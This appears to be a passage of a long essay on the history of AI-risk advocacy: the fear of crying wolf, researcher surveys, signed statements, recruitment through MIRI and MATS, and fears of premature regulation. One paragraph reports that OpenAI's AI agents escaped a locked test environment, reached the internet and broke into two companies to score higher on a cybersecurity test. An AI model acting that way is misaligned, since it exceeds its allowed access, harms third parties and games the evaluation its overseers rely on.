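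Grace's moral argument does not really answer Byrnes, because he was making a prediction, and researchers may resent a campaign even if they have no right to. Her factual argument does answer him, if researchers are as worried as she says. She suspected that the sceptics who could not be persuaded were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI risk community, especially on Twitter. If she was right, members of that community had mistaken the scorn of these sceptics for the opinion of AI researchers in general.

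By 2026 the worry had shifted from what campaigners ask for to how they talk about their opponents. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that activists who describe leaders as each other's enemies make conflict more likely, and that conflict can end in catastrophe. Its example is a public post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. One commenter added that calling researchers evil repels them and makes them less inclined to change their minds. Others replied that people who can't bring themselves to call the builders of a lethal machine enemies won't convince anyone that they think it is lethal. None of them gave an example of a researcher whom harsh language had driven away or won over.

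### Crying wolf

People who issue a warning can also lose credibility later, when it seems not to have come true. In the 2013 discussion about genetically modified food, a participant said they worried most about an overreaction followed by a dismissive backlash, which would leave the subject far worse off than if it had stayed obscure.

Ten years later this had become a practical question. In mid-2023, with newspapers and governments suddenly interested, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the effort to raise awareness might have been "too successful too soon". Its author thought AI able to threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away. If so, the public would see useful products and the harms that the companies' critics were already describing, such as biased decisions, but no catastrophe, and by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly. The real danger might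 then be just beginning, when politicians who had risked their reputations on the issue would least want to hear about it again.

The post recommended that advocates say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous systems would arrive, avoid gloating, and build good relations with the people working on present harms, who might look like the ones who had been right. It did not call for silence. One reader replied that even if dangerous systems were twenty or thirty years off, AI would do impressive things in the meantime, and few people would think the warnings had been foolish. The author called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader disagreed, arguing that people who benefit from a technology and see no disaster will conclude that it is harmless.

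So the fear depended on slow progress, and progress has been fast. Forecasts by people who warned about AI have also held up fairly well where anyone could check them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes its typical forecaster as a junior AI professional who expects human-level AI by 2040 and thinks it might have horrible consequences. On five benchmarks related to AI research, the median forecast was mostly accurate. These results cover only one year, and they measure what AI can do rather than whether it will kill anyone. But people accuse forecasters of crying wolf when their predictions fail, and the prediction of powerful AI, at least, came true.

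Some of the predicted trouble has also appeared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". It is not yet 2028, and a long stall in AI could still make the warnings of 2023 look foolish, but at the end of 2026 there is little sign of that among the people who build the systems.

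### What scientists said when somebody asked them

Scott Alexander became interested in AI risk around 2007. He recalled in 2015 that most people at the time told him to come back when somebody other than random cranks on the internet believed in it. Over the next few years, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk said they were worried, as did philosophers, physicists and investors. People then replied that these figures might be clever, but that real AI experts were not concerned.

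Alexander responded with a list of ten eminent living researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its risks. They included Stuart Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Richard Sutton, the co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. He picked the names to counter articles that had also been selective, so the list doesn't show how common such views were. Not all ten shared his concern, since Hans Moravec expected machines to replace humanity and looked forward to it. Alexander also quotes a more telling remark from Russell, who had found that senior people who had never shown any concern in public privately thought the field should take the issue very seriously. Russell was describing, from inside the profession, the same fear of association that Jonah S. had described.

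Surveys reduce that fear somewhat because respondents can answer anonymously. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reported an early poll of experts, noted that some people ignored the risks or considered them science fiction. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050, though people who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to reply.

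AI Impacts, Grace's research group, later ran larger surveys. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that autumn, 738 researchers replied, and Grace summarises their median answer as a 5 to 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity or do something about as bad. The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked them about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people answered the version that asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 AI models.

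Critics found these numbers misleading. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question and points to the ties between such surveys and effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Skill at building an AI system also may not give anyone special knowledge of whether later systems will kill people. These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger. They matter less for judging whether the profession thought the subject was for cranks, because researchers who thought so could have answered zero, and half of those surveyed answered 5% or more.

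Judged against these numbers, a messenger can still easily sound unhinged. The Harvard audience's starting median was ten times the researchers' figure. Someone who says that extinction is nearly certain is still far from the typical AI researcher's view, although both are now discussing the same subject.

The newest survey asked about policy. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's fear that researchers would regard people who ask for such measures as Luddites.

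### Names on paper

Signed statements can remove the stigma from a subject, which anonymous opinions can't do because nobody knows who holds them. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most celebrated researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of other scientists and public figures.

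The sentence was short enough for people with quite different views to sign. It gave no probability and asked for no particular law. Its main effect was probably on other researchers. The forum post expressing worry about early success said that senior figures who were now speaking up made it easier for concerned colleagues who had kept quiet to speak up too. Its author still believed that most AI researchers did not see a serious and imminent danger and would push back.

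Three years later, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter says that AI progress may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It argues that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, the day the letter appeared, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 by 2 August. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines.

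The 2026 open letter from AI lab employees is cautious, and does not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". Signing took little courage for many of them, because OpenAI issued its own statement in support, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and employees rarely get into trouble for agreeing with their chief scientist. But the fact that signing was so safe, and that some of the most senior people in the industry wanted their names on the letter, shows how far the stigma had faded since 2010, when a graduate student worried that association with the subject would damage people's standing.

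Stronger claims had also become respectable. In September 2026 a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that prominent AI scientists backed the warning.

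### Where the respectability came from

Silence deserves the least credit. Avoiding the press and politicians did not prevent the remarks that troubled Jonah S., which came from an institute that was running no mass campaign. Nor did it hide the forum's oddities from people like the newcomer, who met them by reading it. As far as the surveys and the letter show, three years of open advocacy after 2022 did not drive researchers away either. Silence may still have helped by sparing the field an early failure. If SIAI had run a loud campaign in 2005, scientists in 2023 might have remembered it unfavorably, but that outcome may never have been likely.

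The case for crediting better messengers is stronger, and people on both sides of the argument make it. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, which is hostile to the movement, says that the ideas began among academics and "internet denizens" and gained influence partly through endorsements from scientists like Hawking and Hinton. Alexander's history fits that account, but it also shows that a messenger's prestige does not carry over to every audience. Hawking made the subject respectable for people who admire physicists, while AI researchers waited for other AI researchers to endorse it. The chain that Jonah S. described seems to run in both directions, since an admired speaker also raises the subject's standing and makes it safer for others to join.

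But the respectable messengers had to hear the argument from somebody. Grace credits Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other early thinkers with convincing many people, including her, without writing a compelling, accessible account that took less than two hours to read. If these thinkers had kept silent until they sounded respectable, fewer respectable people would have been able to take up their argument.

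Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date given in the 2022 survey. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction hardly changed, and if anything fell. This suggests that the new AI systems mainly made an old worry urgent. Signers of the 2026 letter describe a similar effect. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, writes in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the speed of progress keeps surprising her however often she revises her predictions.

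The number of signers makes the letter look like stronger evidence than it is that researchers had stopped thinking the argument cranky. Grace noted in 2022 that many people from the safety community had gone to work on AI capabilities, and that some were running the companies. An unknown share of the signers had therefore believed the argument before they were hired, and some had taken the job because of it.

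## Fear that publicity would attract the wrong people

People were asking for a short, accessible account of AI risk long before Grace remarked on the lack of one. In 2013 a LessWrong user asked, in *MIRI strategy*, why the institute had no pamphlet, blog post or video to persuade ordinary readers that AI could be dangerous, and said that making one should be its top priority. About 20 minutes of conversation had persuaded this user. The user argued that a good explanation might reach a million people, some of whom would give money, while a new theorem would be just one theorem. The user suggested that MIRI write for the average college graduate, try two versions on a few of the intended readers, revise until the explanation stopped improving, and then ask every donor and forum member to pass it on. The user also wondered whether anything on MIRI's website would convince a McKinsey consultant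 who had never read LessWrong, or an entrepreneur with $20 million and no background in mathematics.

Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, replied that pamphlets work for causes like wells in Africa but not for MIRI's mission. His main reason was that Yudkowsky's direct appeals to people about AI in the institute's early years had selected for "interest in future technology", when MIRI needed people "able to think". When Yudkowsky gave them a basic argument, such as that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, all but a few good people responded more or less at random.

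Muehlhauser's argument is about whom publicity attracts, and it doesn't assume that the public is stupid. A leaflet about thinking machines appeals to people who like the idea of them, and liking the idea has little to do with being good at judging arguments about it. Some of those people will want to build one, as Yudkowsky did at first.

Yudkowsky's later writing appealed instead to people interested in thinking well. The Sequences, the long series of essays behind LessWrong, are mostly about how people reason and how they fool themselves. In his fan fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry investigates magic by experiment. Anyone who finishes either has shown some of that interest before being asked to worry about AI. Muehlhauser said such readers were much more likely to do something useful once MIRI made its case to them. He also reported that when he asked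 newly useful people how they had found MIRI, the novel was the most common answer.

That is some evidence for the filter, but he asked only people who had turned out to be useful. To judge whether the novel selected better than a short article would have, he also needed to know how many people read it and how many of those who then came to MIRI were no use. Two commenters also doubted that he could learn much from the early failures, because the institute had since become more capable, AI was in the news more, and Yudkowsky had changed many of his views.

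A long text also selects for people with spare time. The user who had asked for the pamphlet agreed that the essays and the novel "filter nicely" for ability, but pointed out that they take a long time to read. Another commenter put the novel at more than half a million words, which is over 30 hours at an ordinary reading speed. A student may have that much time, but the consultant, the entrepreneur and most senior computer scientists probably don't.

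### What a useful recruit costs

Muehlhauser said MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing." When someone reminded him that a short paragraph by I. J. Good had convinced him, he granted that a pamphlet would move some people. He estimated roughly that a charity that digs wells might have to hand out 1,000 pamphlets to find five useful people, and MIRI might have to hand out 100,000.

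That is one useful reader in 200 for wells and one in 20,000 for AI. If a copy costs 50 cents to print and hand out (an invented figure), the 200 copies needed to recruit one person for wells cost $100, and the 20,000 needed for AI cost $10,000. An AI recruit costs a hundred times as much at any price per copy, provided that both pamphlets cost the same.

MIRI was choosing among ways of finding people, not between AI and wells, and Muehlhauser compared those ways only briefly. He thought it cheaper per useful person to distribute the novel at leading universities and technology companies. He said there was good evidence that this worked, but gave no figures.

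A price of $10,000 per useful person is also not obviously bad. MIRI could have recruited ten such people with a tenth of its annual budget of about $1 million. Someone who was around in 2015 later guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI.

The cost per recruit depends heavily on the price of a copy. Forwarding a link costs almost nothing, and at one cent per reader the same response rate gives a recruit for $200. Muehlhauser considered aiming the pamphlet at readers more likely to respond, but objected that distribution and planning would then cost much more. His objection holds only if targeting increases the cost per copy by a larger factor than the response rate. If targeting made each copy five times as expensive and each reader ten times as likely to respond, the cost per recruit would halve.

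The pamphlet's failure is weak evidence about the response rate. If MIRI had handed out 2,000 copies, it should have expected no recruits at Muehlhauser's guess of one per 20,000 readers. Even at one per 2,000, a rate ten times higher, it would have had about a 37% chance of getting none. The failure would have ruled out a rate as high as the one for wells, but not one high enough to make pamphlets worthwhile.

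Muehlhauser's calculation also assigns the other 99,995 readers a value of zero. If they just throw the pamphlet away, a cheap mass appeal can be worth making even if few people respond. The selection argument counts against publicity only if some of these readers do harm, for instance by taking up able people's time or repeating the argument badly to others.

### Bad advocates and blurred ideas

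Other participants in the discussion were worried about bad advocates. Besides the comparison with genetically modified food, one of them brought up Greenpeace. If its supporters took up the cause, people might associate it with Luddites, and this participant wanted a smart student at MIT to hear about the danger first from someone the student could respect. A broad public that cared about AI without understanding it would also make the subject political. Under President Obama, the participant said, the American environmental regulator had done well at limiting mercury pollution, which was not a partisan issue, and badly at limiting carbon dioxide, which was. (Carbon dioxide is also much harder to cut, so the example proves less than it seems to.)

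In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism described a similar worry in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), which compares publicity to the party game in which players whisper a message along a line until it is garbled. Vaughan rates a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much detail it allows, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker can learn from the response. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four counts, while a long personal conversation does well.

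His main example is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Its proponents had explained the idea in a 15-page philosophy paper, and the press reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." People who join because of that headline are joining a slightly different movement from the one its founders intended. Vaughan adds that people who dislike an idea when they first hear of it may never come round to it. A burst of publicity can therefore bring in supporters now but reduce the number the movement could eventually attract. The centre moved away from mass media and towards books, podcasts and meetings in person.

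The headlines show that newspapers simplify, but not that the people the coverage attracted were any worse, or that the people it put off stayed away. Vaughan himself was unsure whether dilution was a serious worry. The model also treats all distortion alike, even though a reader can wrongly believe that AI would act out of spite and still understand that it might kill everyone.

In *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists objects to using the model as a reason to stay off social media. The campaigner accepts that books and conversations convey ideas better, and has some sympathy with avoiding the mass media, but argues that people on social media will discuss an organisation whether or not it takes part. If it stays away, newcomers learn about it from friends of friends and form a picture of an "almost you", which may put them off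 ever meeting the real one. On this view, silence gives a movement less control over whom it attracts.

### Brilliant mathematicians or a whole field

On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky of GiveWell and two young Stanford scientists. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Much of the argument was about whom MIRI should recruit.

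According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Muehlhauser said that technical problems attracted "higher-g thinkers" more easily than strategy research did (*g* stands for general intelligence). He wanted the smartest people in the world to work on the mathematics and then think about strategy as well. Steinhardt called this oversimplified. He said that people have different skills, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

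Yudkowsky was looking for people who tried to find the flaws in their own ideas, which he considered rarer than intelligence. He said that people in computer security invent a system and then try to break it, but people who proposed designs for a safe AI hardly ever asked how their designs could fail. He had thrown out about ten of his own ideas before arriving at a theory that also turned out to be bad. The others were not convinced that this took unusual people. Karnofsky replied that a field can be self-critical even when its members aren't, and that people were careless about Friendly AI because they did not yet take it seriously. Amodei complained that the reasoning was circular, since all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI. Yudkowsky conceded that one newcomer, Benja Fallenstein, might be acquiring the skill after many weeks of work. If people can learn it, a recruiter has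 less reason to demand it in advance. Steinhardt suggested not judging anyone by their proposals for at least the first hundred hours.

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had trained himself, and that it needed a decentralised field of brilliant academics, like string theory. Yudkowsky liked the idea but couldn't see how such a field would finish the work before somebody built AGI. He also disagreed with Steinhardt and Amodei about how to get academics interested. In the summary published by MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky says the institute had to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand it to anyone else, while Steinhardt and Amodei say that a description in English would be enough, something close to the pamphlet but written for researchers.

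Three months later, Muehlhauser described a problem with recruiting through mathematics alone. According to MIRI's published notes of a second conversation, he told Steinhardt that people who treated the problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something very close to what MIRI cared about and produce nothing useful to it. The people who contributed most kept asking how an AI would use the result. MIRI therefore still had to persuade mathematicians to care about AI, although its technical problems were supposed to make this less necessary. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky's writing was poorly suited to persuading them. He said it had drawn many people to LessWrong, but that sceptical researchers don't necessarily want something exciting that evangelises for a particular view.

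### Who came

Karnofsky got something like the field he wanted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, and another 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The paper lists 67 active technical organisations. It puts the number of safety researchers at 40 for Anthropic and 10 for MIRI's technical programme, which it lists as having closed in 2024.

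The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. One commenter noticed that the new version had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. For the same reason, some of the apparent growth since 2022 probably comes from a longer list. The timing is still informative, because technical work began to grow quickly around 2020, before the burst of publicity around 2023, when non-technical work sped up.

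When far more people apply than a field can use, training programmes turn most of them away. MATS, a research fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. It accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. For summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers.

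A language model first removed the applicants who clearly fell short, and language models then scored the rest. Only 804 people got as far as applying to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. In the early 2000s every unsuitable enthusiast who wrote to Yudkowsky could cost him an argument, whereas in 2026 nearly 1,400 applicants cost the mentors no time at all. A field that can sort people after they arrive has less need to choose its publicity so that only the right ones come. (Whether the models choose well is another matter.)

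Steinhardt would have liked the scoring. On the experimental research track, research skills count for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Mathematics is a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total score, which is less than half the weight of soft skills.

There is less evidence on the quality of the people chosen. MATS advertises that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that its fellows have produced more than 200 publications. Only 123 alumni replied to its survey, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented. When it examined whether its selection had improved over time, MATS acknowledged that it can't observe quality directly. It has to rely on mentors' ratings, publications and similar measures, which it took differently in different rounds.

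One critic of the programme raised a concern similar to Muehlhauser's. The critic said in an online discussion that by the end of a recent round, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. In the critic's view, they might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows, but they were worse contributors to the field. The "half" is an impression, and the critic was arguing with someone who thought the fellows had steadily improved. The falling acceptance rate doesn't settle the disagreement, because a programme can become very selective and still select for the wrong thing, as MIRI found with its puzzle-solvers.

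The field also has trouble employing the people it attracts. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 essay by someone who runs an organisation in the field, reports that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. Over four years, those rates would multiply applications by more than ten and working researchers by less than two and a half. The essay attributes the gap to a community that admires researchers and prolific writers and gives too little credit to people who start organisations. Its author has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and says so, but the admiration for writers is plausible in a community that recruited through essays and a novel.

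### Recruits who went to build AI

The most damaging recruit would be someone who learns from the safety community that AGI is possible and then goes into capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. In 2023 critics were already accusing training programmes of growing the field too fast. Kidd (2023) replied for one of them, MATS, in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. MATS estimated that one additional safety researcher offsets five to ten capabilities researchers.

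On that estimate, MATS would do net harm only if more than 83 to 91% of its graduates went into capabilities research. At most a fifth of the earlier alumni work outside safety and security, and presumably not all of those do capabilities research. So the programme easily meets its own standard, even if a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

Averages can hide the cases that matter most. A few of the people the argument inspired went on to found leading AI companies, and it isn't obvious that any ordinary number of safety researchers makes up for one such company. Safety and capabilities work also overlap, because a safety technique that makes a model more reliable makes it easier to sell. The rest of the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In the discussion about the quality of MATS fellows, one participant knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety world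 that made training tasks for AI models. Another replied that the business had only just become very profitable, and that many more start-ups would follow within a year or two.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Some people who enjoy reading half a million words do not enjoy talking to strangers. In 2025 an American advocate for AI legislation estimated how many people in the United States worked on AI governance as researchers and how many as advocates. The advocate used the websites of relevant organisations, and to a lesser extent LinkedIn, to sort people by job title. A "policy analyst" or "fellow" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, while managers and support staff were divided according to what their colleagues did. The count excluded technical researchers, government employees, most professors, and groups that mainly recruit or raise funds.

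The count came to 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one. The advocate compared this to a building site with more surveyors than carpenters, since surveying is useful only in proportion to the number of people building houses. After allowing for researchers who also talk to politicians, there were still nearly three researchers for every advocate.

The count is hard to check because the advocate did not publish the list of names. It also leaves out the ten people at the advocate's own organisation, and adding all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1. The field growth analysis, which covers the whole world, supports the same conclusion. Of the roughly 490 non-technical staff it counts, about 80 work at organisations it classes as doing advocacy, though some of the other organisations must also employ people who lobby.

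The 2013 filter can explain only part of this. Donors decide which jobs exist, and most institutional donors in AI safety had turned down the advocate's organisation. Its staff expected to be looking for work.

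## Fear of premature regulation

The field's largest funder had worried for years about the consequences of lobbying. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, then still part of GiveWell, would make AI a major priority that year. He warned that people trying to do good in this area could easily do harm. If they drew attention to the risk, he argued, journalists might portray it inaccurately, which could make "premature and/or counterproductive regulation" more likely. He believed that publicity had already led to some inaccurate coverage.

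This fear depends on a longer chain of events than the others. Alarm about AI has to spread, voters or experts have to press legislators to act, and legislators have to write rules before anyone knows what makes an advanced AI safe. The rules then have to do harm, which could happen in three ways. They might miss the real danger and leave people believing somebody had dealt with it. They might bind careful developers while careless ones, perhaps in another country, went ahead. Or they might contain mistakes that nobody could correct later.

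Karnofsky thought that regulating the AI of 2016 would probably be unhelpful, because it did a lot of good and posed few risks, and because rules could drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that anyone he funded to study the misuse of AI would want attention for the subject, which might lead to regulation. AI researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. His own enquiries were fairly reassuring on that last point. He and his colleagues had talked to 25 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and met fewer strong ones than they expected. However, a few prominent people who might have been very sceptical declined to talk.

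He thought AI risk had already received so much attention that premature regulation was "a live risk" whatever Open Philanthropy did. He was therefore interested in funding institutions that would publicly analyse whether and when governments should step in, even if they only argued against it for the foreseeable future. Near the end of the post, he listed some reservations, including that he did not want to make the inaccurate coverage worse. He hoped to interest people in reducing the risks without making them see AI as more threatening than beneficial, which is a reason to speak carefully rather than stay silent.

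### Two groups with the same worry

People who were much less worried about AI also feared premature rules. In September 2016 a panel of experts published a report for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running Stanford project. Its section *Guidelines for the Future* calls pressure for tougher regulation inevitable and warns that misunderstanding, "especially against a background of scare-mongering", could turn people against technologies that would benefit everyone. The panel also agreed that trying to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one use to another. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, endorsed this view and reported that calls for regulation were gaining support.

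American Action Forum's *Understanding Calls for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* lists Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking among those calling for regulation. This supports the first part of the chain, since some of the famous people who raised the alarm also asked for rules. The think tank objected that many such proposals did not describe the harms or explain how the market had failed. It also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were hardly better than a coin flip. But this is an awkward argument for waiting, because if nobody can forecast AI, dangerous systems may just as easily arrive sooner than expected.

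The answers that Freitas-Groff collected in 2017 came from people who did expect danger. They gave him four arguments:

1. Nobody knew how to make an advanced AI safe, so there was little to ask a legislator for.
2. Rules could tie the hands of ethical developers and leave AI to bad actors, much as industries move to countries with fewer regulations.
3. Nearly all the problems lay in the future, so working on AI safety was like working on climate change in 1900.
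4. Lethal autonomous weapons, the obvious thing to regulate at the time, might not be clearly harmful.

The first argument described the field fairly. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), begun in 2016, derives considerations that long-term AI policy should give extra weight to. These are useful groundwork, but a legislator could not have turned them into a bill.

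Freitas-Groff still had reservations. He thought governments could already encourage the main developers to coordinate, and could regulate autonomous weapons even if a ban made no sense. The institutions they set up for this might be useful later. He also doubted that careful, friendly outreach had to polarise people.

The comparison with 1900 assumes a very long wait, and some people in the field did expect one. In LessWrong's 2013 discussion of publicity, a participant recalled that the forum's median forecast for the singularity, when machines would far outstrip people, was after 2100. The participant thought 30 years was a sensible planning horizon, which left plenty of time to work out what to ask for. In 2016, however, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution had by 2036. On his forecast, a law that looked premature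 in 2016 might become urgent within two decades.

### Useless or harmful?

Yudkowsky's early objection to regulation was that it would not work. In his chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he sorts plans by how many people have to cooperate. Plans that fail if one small group defects are unworkable, in his view. Plans that need a majority of voters, legislators or countries sometimes work, but they take decades and a lot of luck. Plans that need only enough talent and money in one place are usually the most plausible. He writes that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than pushing through global political change.

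Whether a law could help depended on how AI developed. If the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself, researchers could learn from each other, and it might be enough for most AIs to be safe. Yudkowsky suggested that legislation could then require researchers to report their safety strategies publicly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. But if the first powerful AI could wipe out humanity alone, a single project that broke the law could kill everyone. He expected AI's abilities to jump suddenly, which made the second case more likely, so he concentrated on making the first AI safe. He added that if the jumps did not come, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs safe.

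He was equally unenthusiastic about restricting supercomputers, which he called "a proposal of dubious benefit" that AI researchers would fiercely oppose. He argued that it could not prevent AI forever, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop." But he would not have made a significant effort to oppose such a law, since he did not expect the people building safe AI to need supercomputers. This suggests that he did not fear premature regulation.

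Other writers disagreed about whether governments could control AI research. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a LessWrong post that reviews the debate, cites a 2010 argument by McGinnis that AI research needs only a garage, whereas nuclear weapons need large, visible facilities. It also cites Scherer, who argued in 2015 that regulating AI might be possible because governments and large companies were becoming more prominent in the field. So far Scherer has been right, since a few companies with enormous data centres train the leading models, and lawmakers can identify those models by how much computation they required. Yudkowsky's point about laptops still applies, though, because any fixed threshold will cover more and more developers as computing gets cheaper.

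### If the aim is delay

In 2022, Grace answered the worry about ignorant regulators by arguing that they may have to understand something to speed it up, but don't have to understand a broad area of activity to slow it down. Ignorant regulations, she wrote, "do just fine at that every day", usually by accident. People have held back genetic engineering by disliking it, without knowing how it works.

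One of her examples is the American drug regulator's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that by her figures kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. Regulators kept this very harmful rule from the 1970s to the 2000s, which supports her claim that rules can slow valuable research for a long time and suggests that the fear of uncorrectable mistakes was reasonable.

Grace's reply works best against the first harm, because a rule that misses the danger may still give people time to understand it. It is less convincing if the rule slows only careful developers, a problem Scott Alexander had raised and Grace lists among the objections to slowing AI. A critic of her essay imagined public pressure leading to limits on computing for companies that say they are building AGI. Those companies have safety teams, but a company that dismissed the idea of AGI could escape the limits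 by building much the same systems and calling them tools.

Suppose a careful developer would build AGI in 2035 and a careless one in 2037. A rule that delays the careful developer by one year delays AGI until 2036, and the careful developer still builds it first. A rule that delays the careful developer by five years delays AGI only until 2037, when the careless developer builds it. However strict the rule is, it can't delay AGI by more than the careful developer's two-year lead. So Grace's reply holds if the rule is mild. If the rule is severe, her reply holds only if two more years of preparation are worth having the careless developer build AGI first.

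Grace would answer that the careful developer's work may also make its rival safer. She built a simple model of a race in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into speed, and half the benefit of the careful side's safety work reaches the rival. The careful side then does best by putting everything into safety, even though it is certain to lose the race. Grace says the model is flawed in many ways and its results depend on numbers nobody knows. The results also depend on the careful developer continuing to do safety work and share it, which it couldn't do if a rule put it out of business.

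A recent case suggests that one developer can do little alone to delay dangerous AI. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay was voluntary and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so a strict rule might achieve more. But if the forecast is roughly right, rules that slow one company but not its competitors are a poor way to delay dangerous AI.

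### When the rules came

LessWrong users were wondering about a ban on AI research as early as March 2010. *Is independent AI research likely to continue to be legal?* pointed out that very few people took the risks seriously but that this might change, and asked whether SIAI or the forum's members should do anything specific about it. One reader replied that even in fiction, people outlaw AI research only after it has done harm, and saw no reason to expect anything different in reality.

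For more than a decade, the reader seemed right to be calm about premature regulation. The main European and American measures aimed at the most advanced AI date from 2023 or later, long after the strategists began to worry about such measures.

| Date | Measure | Main requirements | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Developers tell the government about very large training runs and share safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
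| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | These duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models write safety plans, keep a way to shut models down and take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
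| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers stop work on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits | Congress has not passed it |

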